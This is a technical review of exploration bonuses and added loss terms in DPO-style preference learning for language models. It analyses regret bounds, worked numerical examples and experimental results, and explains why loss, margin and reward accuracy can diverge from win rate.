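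Sampling does not change the order under a stronger condition, that a response's advantage never shrinks as its opponent moves further down the order. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition. Sampling can still change the gaps between responses. Chen and colleagues show that, for Bradley-Terry preferences with a few competing good responses and a long tail of poor ones, sampling the better responses more often makes the optimum more concentrated.

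Under Bradley-Terry with full coverage, reweighting the pairs in a dataset leaves DPO's optimum unchanged, but for X, Y and Z it changes the winner. In that case, even if a penalty provably preserves the minimiser, a different choice of pairs would have led to a different minimiser.

When developers sample new pairs from the policy being trained and also update the reference policy, the optimum changes each round. Chen and colleagues find that with aggressive updates, cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate, and strongly ordered preferences can make it collapse onto a few responses. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify milder settings under which the process converges.

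## Exploration bonuses in online preference learning

Online preference learning repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, asks annotators which is better, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. The policy therefore determines which responses appear in its training data, and annotators almost never see responses to which it assigns very low probability.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The better one's reward is higher by 1, but the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.05, the target policy gives the better response a probability of 99.8%, because exp(1/0.05) is about 485 million. But 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy have only a 0.2% chance of including that response, and until it appears, the data provide no reason to change the policy.

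Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can get stuck like this whenever β is below about 0.087. In their two-response example, with a probability that does not shrink as β shrinks, every policy from the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best value of J by at least 1/8. The number of rounds is about 6 when β is 0.05 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01.

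The classical remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The algorithm gives a little-known response a higher reward than the evidence supports, so that the policy tries it. The new comparisons then either confirm that the response is good or correct the estimate. An exploration bonus is a term that inflates rewards in this way. Novelty bonuses in games can rely on visit counts, but a language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so preference learning needs another way to measure how little is known about a response.

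### Moving a round's policy without moving the final one

An exploration bonus has to change the optimal policy of a round. Otherwise, exact training would reach the same policy with or without it, and annotators would compare the same responses. The bonus is meant to change the policies that collect the data while still letting training end at the original target policy.

Theorems about exploration therefore usually bound *regret* instead of proving invariance. Over T rounds with policies π₁ to π_T, the regret is

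Σ (J(π*) − J(π_t)), with t running from 1 to T.

Here J is the original objective, without the bonus. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, and so does the average KL(π_t ‖ π*), because J(π*) − J(π_t) = β · KL(π_t ‖ π*). A regret bound can therefore hold with a bonus in every round, as long as the bonus's influence fades as data accumulate. The bound covers only one algorithm with one schedule of weights, whereas an invariance proof covers any weight and any amount of data.

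### Rewarding the best achievable value

One way to be optimistic is to prefer, among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the reward that promises the most. The value that a reward r promises is the highest J that any policy can reach under it. By the formula for the target policy, this is J*(r) = β log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The reward model then minimises

(Bradley-Terry loss of r) − κ · J*(r),

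where κ is the weight of the bonus.

This objective has no minimum, because adding a constant c to every reward raises J* by c without changing the fit to the comparisons or the optimal policy. In the running example, rewards of (0, 1, 2) give a J* of 1.027, and rewards of (1000, 1001, 1002) give 1001.027. With κ at 0.1, the second set's loss is 100 lower, though both sets have the same target policy. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem and builds its method around a solution.

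Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in Lemma 3.1 of *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that, under the usual KL penalty (reverse KL), fitting the reward with or without the bonus leads to the same set of policies. The proof replaces r with DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/πref). Then exp(r/β) is π/πref, whose average under the reference policy is always 1, so the bonus is β log 1 = 0 for every policy and only the plain DPO loss remains.

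The implicit reward is the member of its equivalence class for which log Z is zero, so the lemma depends on how DPO fixes the constant. If the lemma is read literally, as minimising over all rewards, no minimum exists. The same bonus can work if the constant is fixed another way. Suppose that annotators have compared only B with C, and that rewards must lie between 0 and 2. The comparisons put C's reward 1 above B's, and a small bonus then selects rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The next policy would answer A 62% of the time, so the bonus favours the unknown response, as optimism should.

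### The same bonus under other divergences

Some developers replace the KL penalty with another f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference policy, where u = π(y|x)/πref(y|x) and f is convex with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL has f(u) = u log u. Forward KL, which swaps the two policies, has f(u) = −log u.

At the optimum under such a penalty, the reward equals βf′(u) plus a constant for each prompt. Setting that constant to zero, as DPO-style losses implicitly do, turns the bonus into β times the average under πref of

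h(u) = u · f′(u) − f(u).

The derivative of h is u · f″(u). Li and colleagues state in Theorem 3.3 that whenever this derivative is monotone, the bonus drives the policy to coincide with the reference policy. The bonus would then favour the responses that the policy already produces most, which is the opposite of exploration.

The theorem holds only for some divergences. The average of u under the reference policy is always 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of h(u) is highest at u = 1 if h is concave and lowest there if h is convex. The proof finds a stationary point but doesn't check whether it is a maximum or a minimum.

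| Divergence | u · f″(u), up to a constant factor | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | none |
| Forward KL | 1/u | towards the reference policy |
| Hellinger | 1/√u | towards the reference policy |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(1 + u) | towards the reference policy |
| Pearson chi-squared | u | away from the reference policy |

Li and colleagues list Pearson chi-squared among the failures, but its bonus is the average of u² up to a constant. In the example, that average is 1 at the reference policy and 5 for a policy that always gives C, the reference policy's least likely response. The bonus also pushes the policy away from the reference policy if the penalty mixes chi-squared with KL.

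Their derivation also contains a less serious error. It normalises the optimal policy by dividing by a factor, as in the KL formula. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the correct general form, which subtracts a constant from the reward before applying the inverse of f′. They also note that rewards differing only by a prompt-only term share the same optimal policy. The error doesn't affect the table, because the bonus there depends only on βf′(u) with the constant set to zero.

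### Fixing the constant with a calibration policy

Cen and colleagues keep the value bonus but allow only rewards whose average, over prompts and over responses drawn from a fixed *calibration policy* πcal, is zero. Any reward can be made to meet this condition by adding a suitable constant, so the restriction excludes no policy. The constants can still differ between prompts, but the condition fixes their average, so they can no longer raise the bonus.

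The bonus now takes a simple form. As in the derivation of DPO, any reward r equals β log(π_r/πref) + β log Z(x), where π_r is its optimal policy. The average of r under πcal is zero, which gives

J*(r) = −β · (average under πcal of log(π_r/πref)).

Subtracting α · J* from the DPO loss therefore adds αβ times the average of log(π/πref) under πcal. That average equals −KL(πcal ‖ π) plus a term that does not depend on π, so the method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), minimises

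DPO loss − αβ · KL(πcal ‖ π).

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the policy away from the calibration policy πcal. When no new comparisons are available, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign, which makes the method pessimistic and pulls the policy towards πcal. If the calibration responses are the winners in the dataset, the reversed term is the likelihood term from the previous section.

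Pushing the policy away from πcal encourages it to try unknown responses only if πcal favours responses that annotators have already compared. Suppose again that annotators have compared only B with C, and let πcal be the reference policy. With β = 1 and the ratio of C to B fixed by the data, the value bonus is 1.68 whether A has a probability of 1% or 99%. At 1%, the reward for A is low, and the rewards for B and C are higher to keep the average at zero. If πcal instead draws B and C equally often, the bonus rises from −0.66 when A has a probability of 1% to 3.93 when it has 99%.

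Li and colleagues report that VPO uses the losing responses for calibration in practice. These responses change as the policy changes, whereas the theory requires a calibration policy that does not depend on the algorithm. Li and colleagues instead object that the rewards of losing responses don't average zero, but this is a weaker objection because adding a constant to the rewards can always make the average zero.

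For rewards that are linear in d known features, Cen and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ_cal · d · T), up to logarithmic factors. C bounds the size of the reward parameters, and κ_cal is the largest ratio of πcal to πref. The √T rate matches that of standard optimistic methods that observe rewards directly. But with C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. The theorem's weight α contains the inverse of this factor, so a developer who used that weight would add almost no bonus.

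In simulations with ten possible responses and β = 1, adding the bonus with a well-chosen α reduced long-run regret. It slightly increased regret over the first 100 rounds, as expected for a method that tries unknown responses first.

### A log-likelihood term with a shrinking weight

Xie and colleagues arrive at nearly the same term by a different route. In each round, their method, XPO, samples one response from the current policy and a second from the reference policy. It then minimises the sum of the DPO losses plus

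α · Σ log π(second response), with the sum over all comparisons so far.

The term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy, which leaves more for other responses. It is the opposite of the likelihood term that developers add to stop displacement, and it equals VPO's bonus when πcal is set to πref.

The same term appears in SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models), another method from 2024. As Li and colleagues describe it, SELM subtracts the average reward of reference responses from the value it maximises. Any constant added to the rewards then cancels, and under the KL penalty the difference equals −β times the average of log π over reference responses, plus a constant.

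With a fixed weight, the term changes the optimal policy permanently. In the running example, suppose that annotators compare all three pairs equally often and that the term averages over reference responses. A weight of 0.1 per comparison then moves the optimum from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to about (0.104, 0.234, 0.662), and a weight of 0.01 moves it to (0.173, 0.289, 0.538). Above about 0.16, the combined loss has no minimum, because making A and B ever less likely lowers the loss through the bonus by more than it raises the DPO loss. The theory rules this out by assuming that log(π/πref) is bounded.

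Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues states that with high probability the best policy from T rounds has a shortfall J(π*) − J(π) of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

R_max is the largest possible reward, V_max/β bounds the log-ratio to the reference policy, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C_cov, the coverability coefficient, measures how well a single distribution over responses could cover all the responses those policies might produce. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. The bound therefore avoids the factor of exp(1/β) that plain online DPO can have. The bound requires that the policy class contains the target policy and that the developer can identify the best round, for example with validation data.

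The theorem sets α in proportion to β/√T, with T fixed in advance, so planning for 100 times as many comparisons divides the bonus's weight on each comparison by 10. In VPO's theorem α grows as √T, but VPO adds one average to a sum of T losses, so the bonus's weight relative to each comparison also falls as 1/√T. As this weight shrinks, the optimum returns to the target, provided the comparisons cover the responses.

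Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the method from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the responses well.

### A general bonus and its experiments

Li and colleagues want a bonus that also works with other divergences. They call a bonus optimistic if its effect on the probability of a response weakens as past policies produce that response more often. Since the mixture of past policies is hard to compute, they use the reference policy instead. The bonus then measures rarity under the reference policy rather than uncertainty, and a response can be rare because it is nonsense.

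Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) replaces u in h(u) with a function that falls as π(y|x) rises. Under reverse KL, GEB is the average of that function over reference responses. The three versions they test use −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), up to constants. The term in SELM and XPO corresponds to −log π. None of these is designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The experiments used three rounds of online training on two models of seven to eight billion parameters, with a reward model in place of annotators. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty.

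| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| DPO with the uncorrected value bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB with −π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

The first two rows have identical results because the two losses are the same function. This match follows from Lemma 3.1 and is not independent evidence for it. Under forward KL and Hellinger, the uncorrected bonus pulls towards the reference policy, and it lowered the win rate in three of four cases, for example from 71.11% to 68.17% for Llama with Hellinger.

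The older methods show no consistent advantage over DPO. XPO is 1.3 points ahead on one model and 0.7 behind on the other. GEB leads DPO on both, but its κ was chosen as the best of five values, which favours it when scores are noisy. Five repeated runs of DPO and the three GEB versions give better evidence. On Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5% (standard deviation 1.3) and the GEB versions averaged 79.6% to 80.6%. On Llama, DPO averaged 72.9% and the GEB versions 73.9% to 74.6%, but the difference for the −π version was not significant (p = 0.145). The ranking also changes with the test. The arctanh version did best on Llama in the table but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (24.9% against 25.7%).

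Exploration may explain little of these gains. The share of distinct two-token sequences in the sampled responses was similar for DPO (0.270) and GEB (0.269 to 0.274). Li and colleagues also found that GEB works better when they compute the bonus only on losing responses. They argue that losing responses lie in rarely sampled regions, but the algorithm draws winners and losers from the same policy. The bonus also makes the responses it is computed on less likely, so applying it to rarely sampled ones would discourage exploration. A simpler explanation is that restricting the bonus to losing responses strengthens DPO's existing pressure against them.

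It is also unclear which probability the experiments used. The formula uses the probability of a whole response, which is so small that the −π bonus would be practically zero. Li and colleagues report good results when the bonus is between a hundredth and a millionth of the main loss, so they presumably averaged over tokens in some way.

### Measuring uncertainty directly

A bonus can also depend on what annotators have actually compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by a list of d features taken from a language model's hidden states. If ψ is the difference between the features of two responses, the bonus for that pair is proportional to

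√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where V adds up ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. After n comparisons in the same direction of feature space, the bonus in that direction falls roughly as 1/√n. Their method, DEPO, adds it to the reward gap inside a sigmoid, so that the policy gets credit for responses that might plausibly win.

Its theorem bounds a different kind of regret, which measures how much less often the policy's responses win than an optimal policy's would. This measure has no KL term, so a low value does not imply that the policy is close to π*. The main bound grows as d√T. Zhang and colleagues present a second bound as potentially tighter, but apart from logarithmic factors it never is. It replaces the d√T term with √(dT/γ) plus a term that does not grow with T, where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the feature space. They also assume that ψ has length at most 1,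 so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

The practical loss also departs from the theory. It computes the bonus on stored responses, where the uncertainty estimate is a fixed number that affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid. With the published settings, this number is about 0.02 for a typical pair, so it changes the bonus's gradient for that pair by at most 2%. As printed, the term also rewards making the stored second response more likely, whereas the bonus it approximates would make that response less likely.

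After three rounds on Llama 3 8B, win rates on held-out prompts were 72.5% for DPO, 72.9% for XPO, 73.2% for POPO (a related method with no uncertainty estimate) and 74.1% for DEPO, each give or take about 0.6 points. DPO had scored 62.4% after the first round, so the extra rounds mattered much more than the bonus. Doubling DEPO's exploration weight lowered its win rate to 72.4%, just below DPO's. DEPO may well be slightly better in this setting, but given the loss as printed, its uncertainty estimate is unlikely to be the reason.

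Wu, Shi and colleagues analyse a more direct version for general f-divergences. They add a bonus to each reward, equal to the largest disagreement about that reward among reward functions that agree on past comparisons. The regret then grows only as log T. For reverse KL, the regret bound is proportional to 1/β, with no exponential factor. The bound is smaller for the mixture of chi-squared and KL, and larger for forward KL. The bonus is hard to compute for a large model because it requires optimising over reward functions in every round.

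Their second algorithm explores without a bonus by sampling more often the responses whose probability would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. Under reverse KL, that sampling distribution is the current policy, which the algorithm mixes with versions of it tilted towards high and low rewards. Its shortfall eventually shrinks as 1/T.

### Is a bonus necessary?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the bonus altogether. In each round they fit the reward, take its KL-regularised optimal policy, and compare a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. They prove that the regret is at most of order

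exp(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d_E measures how complex they are, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Two properties of the KL penalty make this possible. First, the objective is flat near its maximum. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in C's reward lowers J by only 0.0012, and an error of 0.2 lowers it by 0.0049. Errors in the fitted reward shrink roughly as 1/√t, so the loss in J per round shrinks as 1/t, and the total loss over T rounds grows as log T. Second, the penalty keeps the policy random. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, so no response permanently disappears from the data.

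The second property also produces the factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and more than 10⁴³ when β is 0.01. The theorem is therefore consistent with the proof by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can need exponentially many rounds. Greedy sampling has a better rate in T than a bonus like XPO's, but a worse dependence on β.

Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods in simulations with six possible responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues also found it competitive in simulations with ten responses and other divergences. The six-response simulations used β = 1, where the exponential factor hardly matters, so they are weak evidence about language models trained with β between 0.01 and 0.1.

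A bonus should help most when the reference policy rarely produces good responses, and Li and colleagues tested this. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, they gave the best one a very low starting probability. DPO settled on a worse response, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. They then trained models on about 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 7B had failed to solve within two attempts. Across three mathematics benchmarks, models trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts, while those trained with GEB solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. This gain of 5 to 6 points is about three times the average gain in win rate on ordinary prompts. But success within 16 attempts depends on variety as well as accuracy, so a policy that has moved away from the original target could also score well.

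## Loss reductions that the added term produces by itself

In the running example, no policy can bring the DPO loss below 0.510. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to the winner's lead in every pair, so that the loss becomes

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + 1).

At the reference policy, before the first update, the plain DPO loss is 0.693, but the new loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313, which is below the limit. The extra 1 always goes to the response the annotator chose, so the loss no longer measures how well the policy predicts the choice.

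The offset also weakens training. At the start, the gradient weight on each comparison falls from 0.5 to 0.27. When all three pairs are equally common, the optimum moves to about (0.261, 0.315, 0.424), where the new loss is 0.243 but the original loss is 0.523. SimPO's margin has the opposite sign. Subtracting 1 from the lead raises DPO's starting loss to 1.313, but neither this value nor the offset's 0.313 is evidence of how good a method is.

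Other terms lower the loss whenever the policy moves away from the reference policy, whether the change is good or bad. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a self-alignment term to DPO. The model samples its own responses and receives its own implicit reward, β₁ log(π/πref), minus a penalty of β₂ log(π/πref). The average of this is (β₁ − β₂) · KL(π ‖ πref), which increases with distance from the reference policy when β₁ is above β₂, the setting that worked best. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, giving the term a weight of 0.03 raised the win rate against the starting model from 83.1% to 87.8%. With a weight of 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and with 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

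### Terms with their own trainable parameters

Suppose each response in the example also has an adjustable bonus b(y), starting at zero, and we add b(y_w) − b(y_l) inside σ. The loss then depends only on the sum of each response's implicit reward and bonus. Bonuses of (0, 1, 2) bring the loss to its minimum of 0.510 without any change to the initial policy.

The implicit reward and the bonus each account for a share of the reward gaps, and the one that changes faster in training accounts for more. With one logit per response, plain gradient descent and equal step sizes, the implicit reward changes β² times as much as the bonus. If β is 1, the shares are equal, and the policy ends at (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), as if β had been 2. If β is 0.1, the implicit reward accounts for about 1% of the gaps, and the policy ends at (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), although the target policy at that β gives C more than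 99.9%. The final loss is 0.510 in both cases.

If a single adjustable number c is added to every winner's lead, the loss approaches zero as c grows. With c = 5, the loss at the reference policy is 0.007 and the gradient weight is just as small, so the policy barely moves. Methods that train their margins therefore need a constraint, such as the penalty in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Even with the constraint, the loss can fall because the margins changed.

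An added term with its own parameters can't raise the minimum loss if some setting of those parameters switches the term off, because the policy can still reach every loss it could reach alone. This holds even if the term is useless. In the limited policy model of Shi and colleagues, the policy can't raise one good response above the bad one without pushing the other good response below it. If the good responses have a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, plain DPO can't get the loss below 0.693. An adjustable bonus lowers that minimum to 0.619, but the policy never moves because the pushes on the two good responses cancel throughout training.

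A low training loss is even easier to reach on real datasets, because most pairs have only one label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, with one label per pair, no finite gap is optimal for plain DPO, provided that no response appears in two pairs. Suppose the recorded winner is the better response by a true gap of 1, and the model has learned a gap of 5 in its favour. The training loss is 0.007, but the average loss on new labels from the same annotators is 1.35, almost twice the 0.693 of an untrained model.

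### Accuracy and margins

Training logs usually include reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward, and the margin, the winner's average lead. Without the added term, every pair ties under the untrained reference policy. Counting the offset of 1 in the lead gives the same policy an accuracy of 100% and a margin of 1. Counting a fixed bonus of (0, 1, 2) instead gives it a margin of 0.82 and an accuracy of 78%, the highest any predictor could reach with annotators this noisy.

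Kwon and colleagues subtract the teacher's term in their margin. The term is usually higher for the losing response, so subtracting it raises the margin in most pairs, whatever the student has learned.

Huang and colleagues point out that the implicit margin equals the true reward margin at the optimum, so any margin beyond that is an error, not progress, even if the policy produced all of it. They used this to select training data, keeping the pairs whose implicit margin fell furthest short of a reward model's. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure gave better results than selecting by either margin alone, for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

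### Three claims that papers run together

A paper proposing an added term may claim that the loss is lower, that the optimal policy is unchanged, and that the model is better. Kwon and colleagues make the last two claims together in their abstract. Each claim needs its own evidence because none of the three implies another.

A lower loss is meaningful only if it is the original loss, computed without the added term on held-out comparisons. The claim that the term leaves the optimal policy unchanged requires a proof, and a single small counterexample can refute it. To show that the model is better, developers need to sample new responses from it and have them judged against those of a baseline tuned with equal care, over several random seeds.

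Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical reason for the last requirement. They prove that the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often a model gives each response is a form of win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. They also show that improving the DPO objective does not always improve the win rate, even though DPO shares its optimum with RLHF.

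Gaps in the data are one cause. When annotators compare only responses B and C, a policy that gives response A 99% of the probability can still reach the lowest possible DPO loss, but its responses would beat the reference policy's only 36% of the time.

Even with full coverage, the DPO loss and J are guaranteed to agree only at the exact optimum, because DPO weights each pair by its frequency in the data, while J weights errors by how often the policy gives the response. Take two policies with implicit rewards of (−1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1.2), up to a constant. With all pairs equally common, the second has a slightly lower DPO loss (0.547 versus 0.551), but the first scores higher on J (0.981 versus 0.951).

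### Does the loss track the quality of the text?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the winning response a higher probability than the losing one. This *ranking accuracy* differs from reward accuracy, which first divides each probability by the reference policy's. Widely used models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On a dataset that records how many annotators preferred each response, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, while the exact optimum of its objective would have ranked about 99% correctly at a typical β.

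The DPO loss can fall a long way without correcting a ranking. If the reference policy gives the losing response a log-probability that is higher than the winner's by c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 50, which is not unusual for long responses, the threshold is 0.007. Even at a loss as low as 0.1, the losing response is still more than 800 billion times as likely as the winner. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but at the lowest validation loss the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

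A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good text, because a good long answer can be less probable than a poor short one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. When they compared it with win rate, the two rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling while the win rate declined.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found in a larger experiment that reward accuracy was also a poor predictor of win rate. The experiment used DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. For DPO and SLiC, neither reward accuracy nor loss had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did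 better on both measures. With a small β, models often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Zhang and Ranganath found that loss is more informative for methods that optimise a form of win rate directly, as RLHF does. Across many such runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p < 0.001), while no choice that affected the target policy significantly predicted win rate. How well a run optimises its objective can evidently matter more than which policy is optimal. In one setting, replacing the learned reward with the judge's own preference probabilities should have improved the target, but the win rate fell from 70.5% to 42.0%.

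In 2026, He and colleagues found similar results when they trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO and had GPT-5.2 judge the responses. As the policy moved away from the reference, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate peaked and then fell. They also tested the implicit reward of a policy trained with their own method, using pairs of responses sampled from that policy during training. The implicit reward matched the judge's choice 60.3% of the time early on and 54.6% at the end of the epoch. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports a similar 55.4% for the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter DPO model, against 70.0% for a strong separate reward model. Choosing at random would score 50%.

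*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared 16 DPO configurations of a nine-billion-parameter model on simulated customer-service tasks. The table shows three of them.

| Run | Average margin | Reward accuracy | Winner's implicit reward (without β) | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2.83 | 0.93 | +0.03 | best overall |
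| 150 steps | 3.93 | 0.91 | −0.28 | banking tasks collapsed |
| 150 steps, smaller β, faster learning | 5.05 | 0.94 | −1.16 | forgot airline and retail tasks |

Selecting by margin or accuracy would have picked the worst of these runs. Tang recommends checking that the winner's implicit reward stays positive. That check may suit this setting, but the evidence for it comes from one model and 161 preference pairs. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, by contrast, the win rate improved at first as the winners became less likely, then fell after a certain point.

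Separate reward models have the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this the "proxy gap". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that results can degrade badly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families, even when the reward model scores well. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. These models' accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasons. However, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

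### A test for an added term

Four checks can separate what a term does to the loss from what it does to the policy.

1. *Remove the term when evaluating.* At each checkpoint, compute the original loss, accuracy and margin on held-out pairs, using only the trained policy and the reference policy.
2. *Train a small case with a known target.* Use a few responses, one logit for each, exact preference probabilities and every pair, and compare the result with π*.
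3. *Replace the term.* Train once with a version that has the same value for every response to a prompt, and again with the values shuffled among the responses.
4. *Compare at equal KL.* Train each version at several values of β and compare the quality of their responses at the same distance from the reference policy.

Suppose a teacher scores the example's three responses t = (0, 0.5, 1), half their true rewards, and a developer adds t(y_w) − t(y_l) inside σ. Earlier methods subtract their offsets, so adding this difference has the opposite effect and moves the optimum away from the responses the teacher favours. The table gives exact results for β = 1 with all three pairs equally common. The win rate is the chance of beating a response from the reference policy.

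| Scores for A, B, C | Reported loss, start and end | Original loss at the end | Final policy | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every response | 0.693, 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.323 | 63.2% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (the teacher's) | 0.550, 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.325, 0.322, 0.353 | 0.084 | 56.7% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 (shuffled) | 0.958, 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.085, 0.229, 0.685 | 0.632 | 68.1% |
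| 1, 0, 0.5 (shuffled) | 0.856, 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.097, 0.430, 0.473 | 0.403 | 63.8% |

With the teacher's scores, the reported loss starts much lower, but every version ends at 0.510 because an unrestricted policy can compensate for any fixed scores. The original loss is above 0.510 in every row but the first, so all three sets of varying scores have changed the optimal policy.

The version whose scores rank the responses backwards has the highest win rate, because the policy has to overcome those scores and so learns exaggerated reward gaps. This advantage disappears when the versions are compared at equal KL. The backwards scores give the same policy as plain DPO with β at 0.67, and the teacher's scores give the same policy as plain DPO with β at 2, so neither improves on tuning β. The last version is slightly worse than plain DPO, which would have a win rate of 64.7% at the same KL.

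The small case has to include every pair, since *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the responses in the data shape which solutions DPO can reach. The replacements are also useful in full-size runs. In DPO, a term that satisfies the terminal condition should give the same model as its constant version, up to numerical error, if both runs use the same random seed and data order. If the models differ, either the term does not cancel or the code has a bug. If the real term does no better than shuffled ones over several seeds, any improvement did not come from its information about the responses.

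Comparing policies by their distance from the reference policy goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against the second model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rates follow the same kind of curve, and used such curves to examine an added length penalty. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, but the penalised model had a lower win rate at low KL and still declined at high KL.

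The term from He et al. does better on this test. In one comparison, their model had a win rate of 87.8% at a KL of 46.8, while DPO had 84.9% at a KL of 16.9. A smaller β alone could have produced the higher win rate and KL. But they also trained DPO at a range of β values, and its win rate fell at the larger KLs where their model's was still rising. The term therefore seems to produce a better model in this setting, even though it changes the optimal policy.
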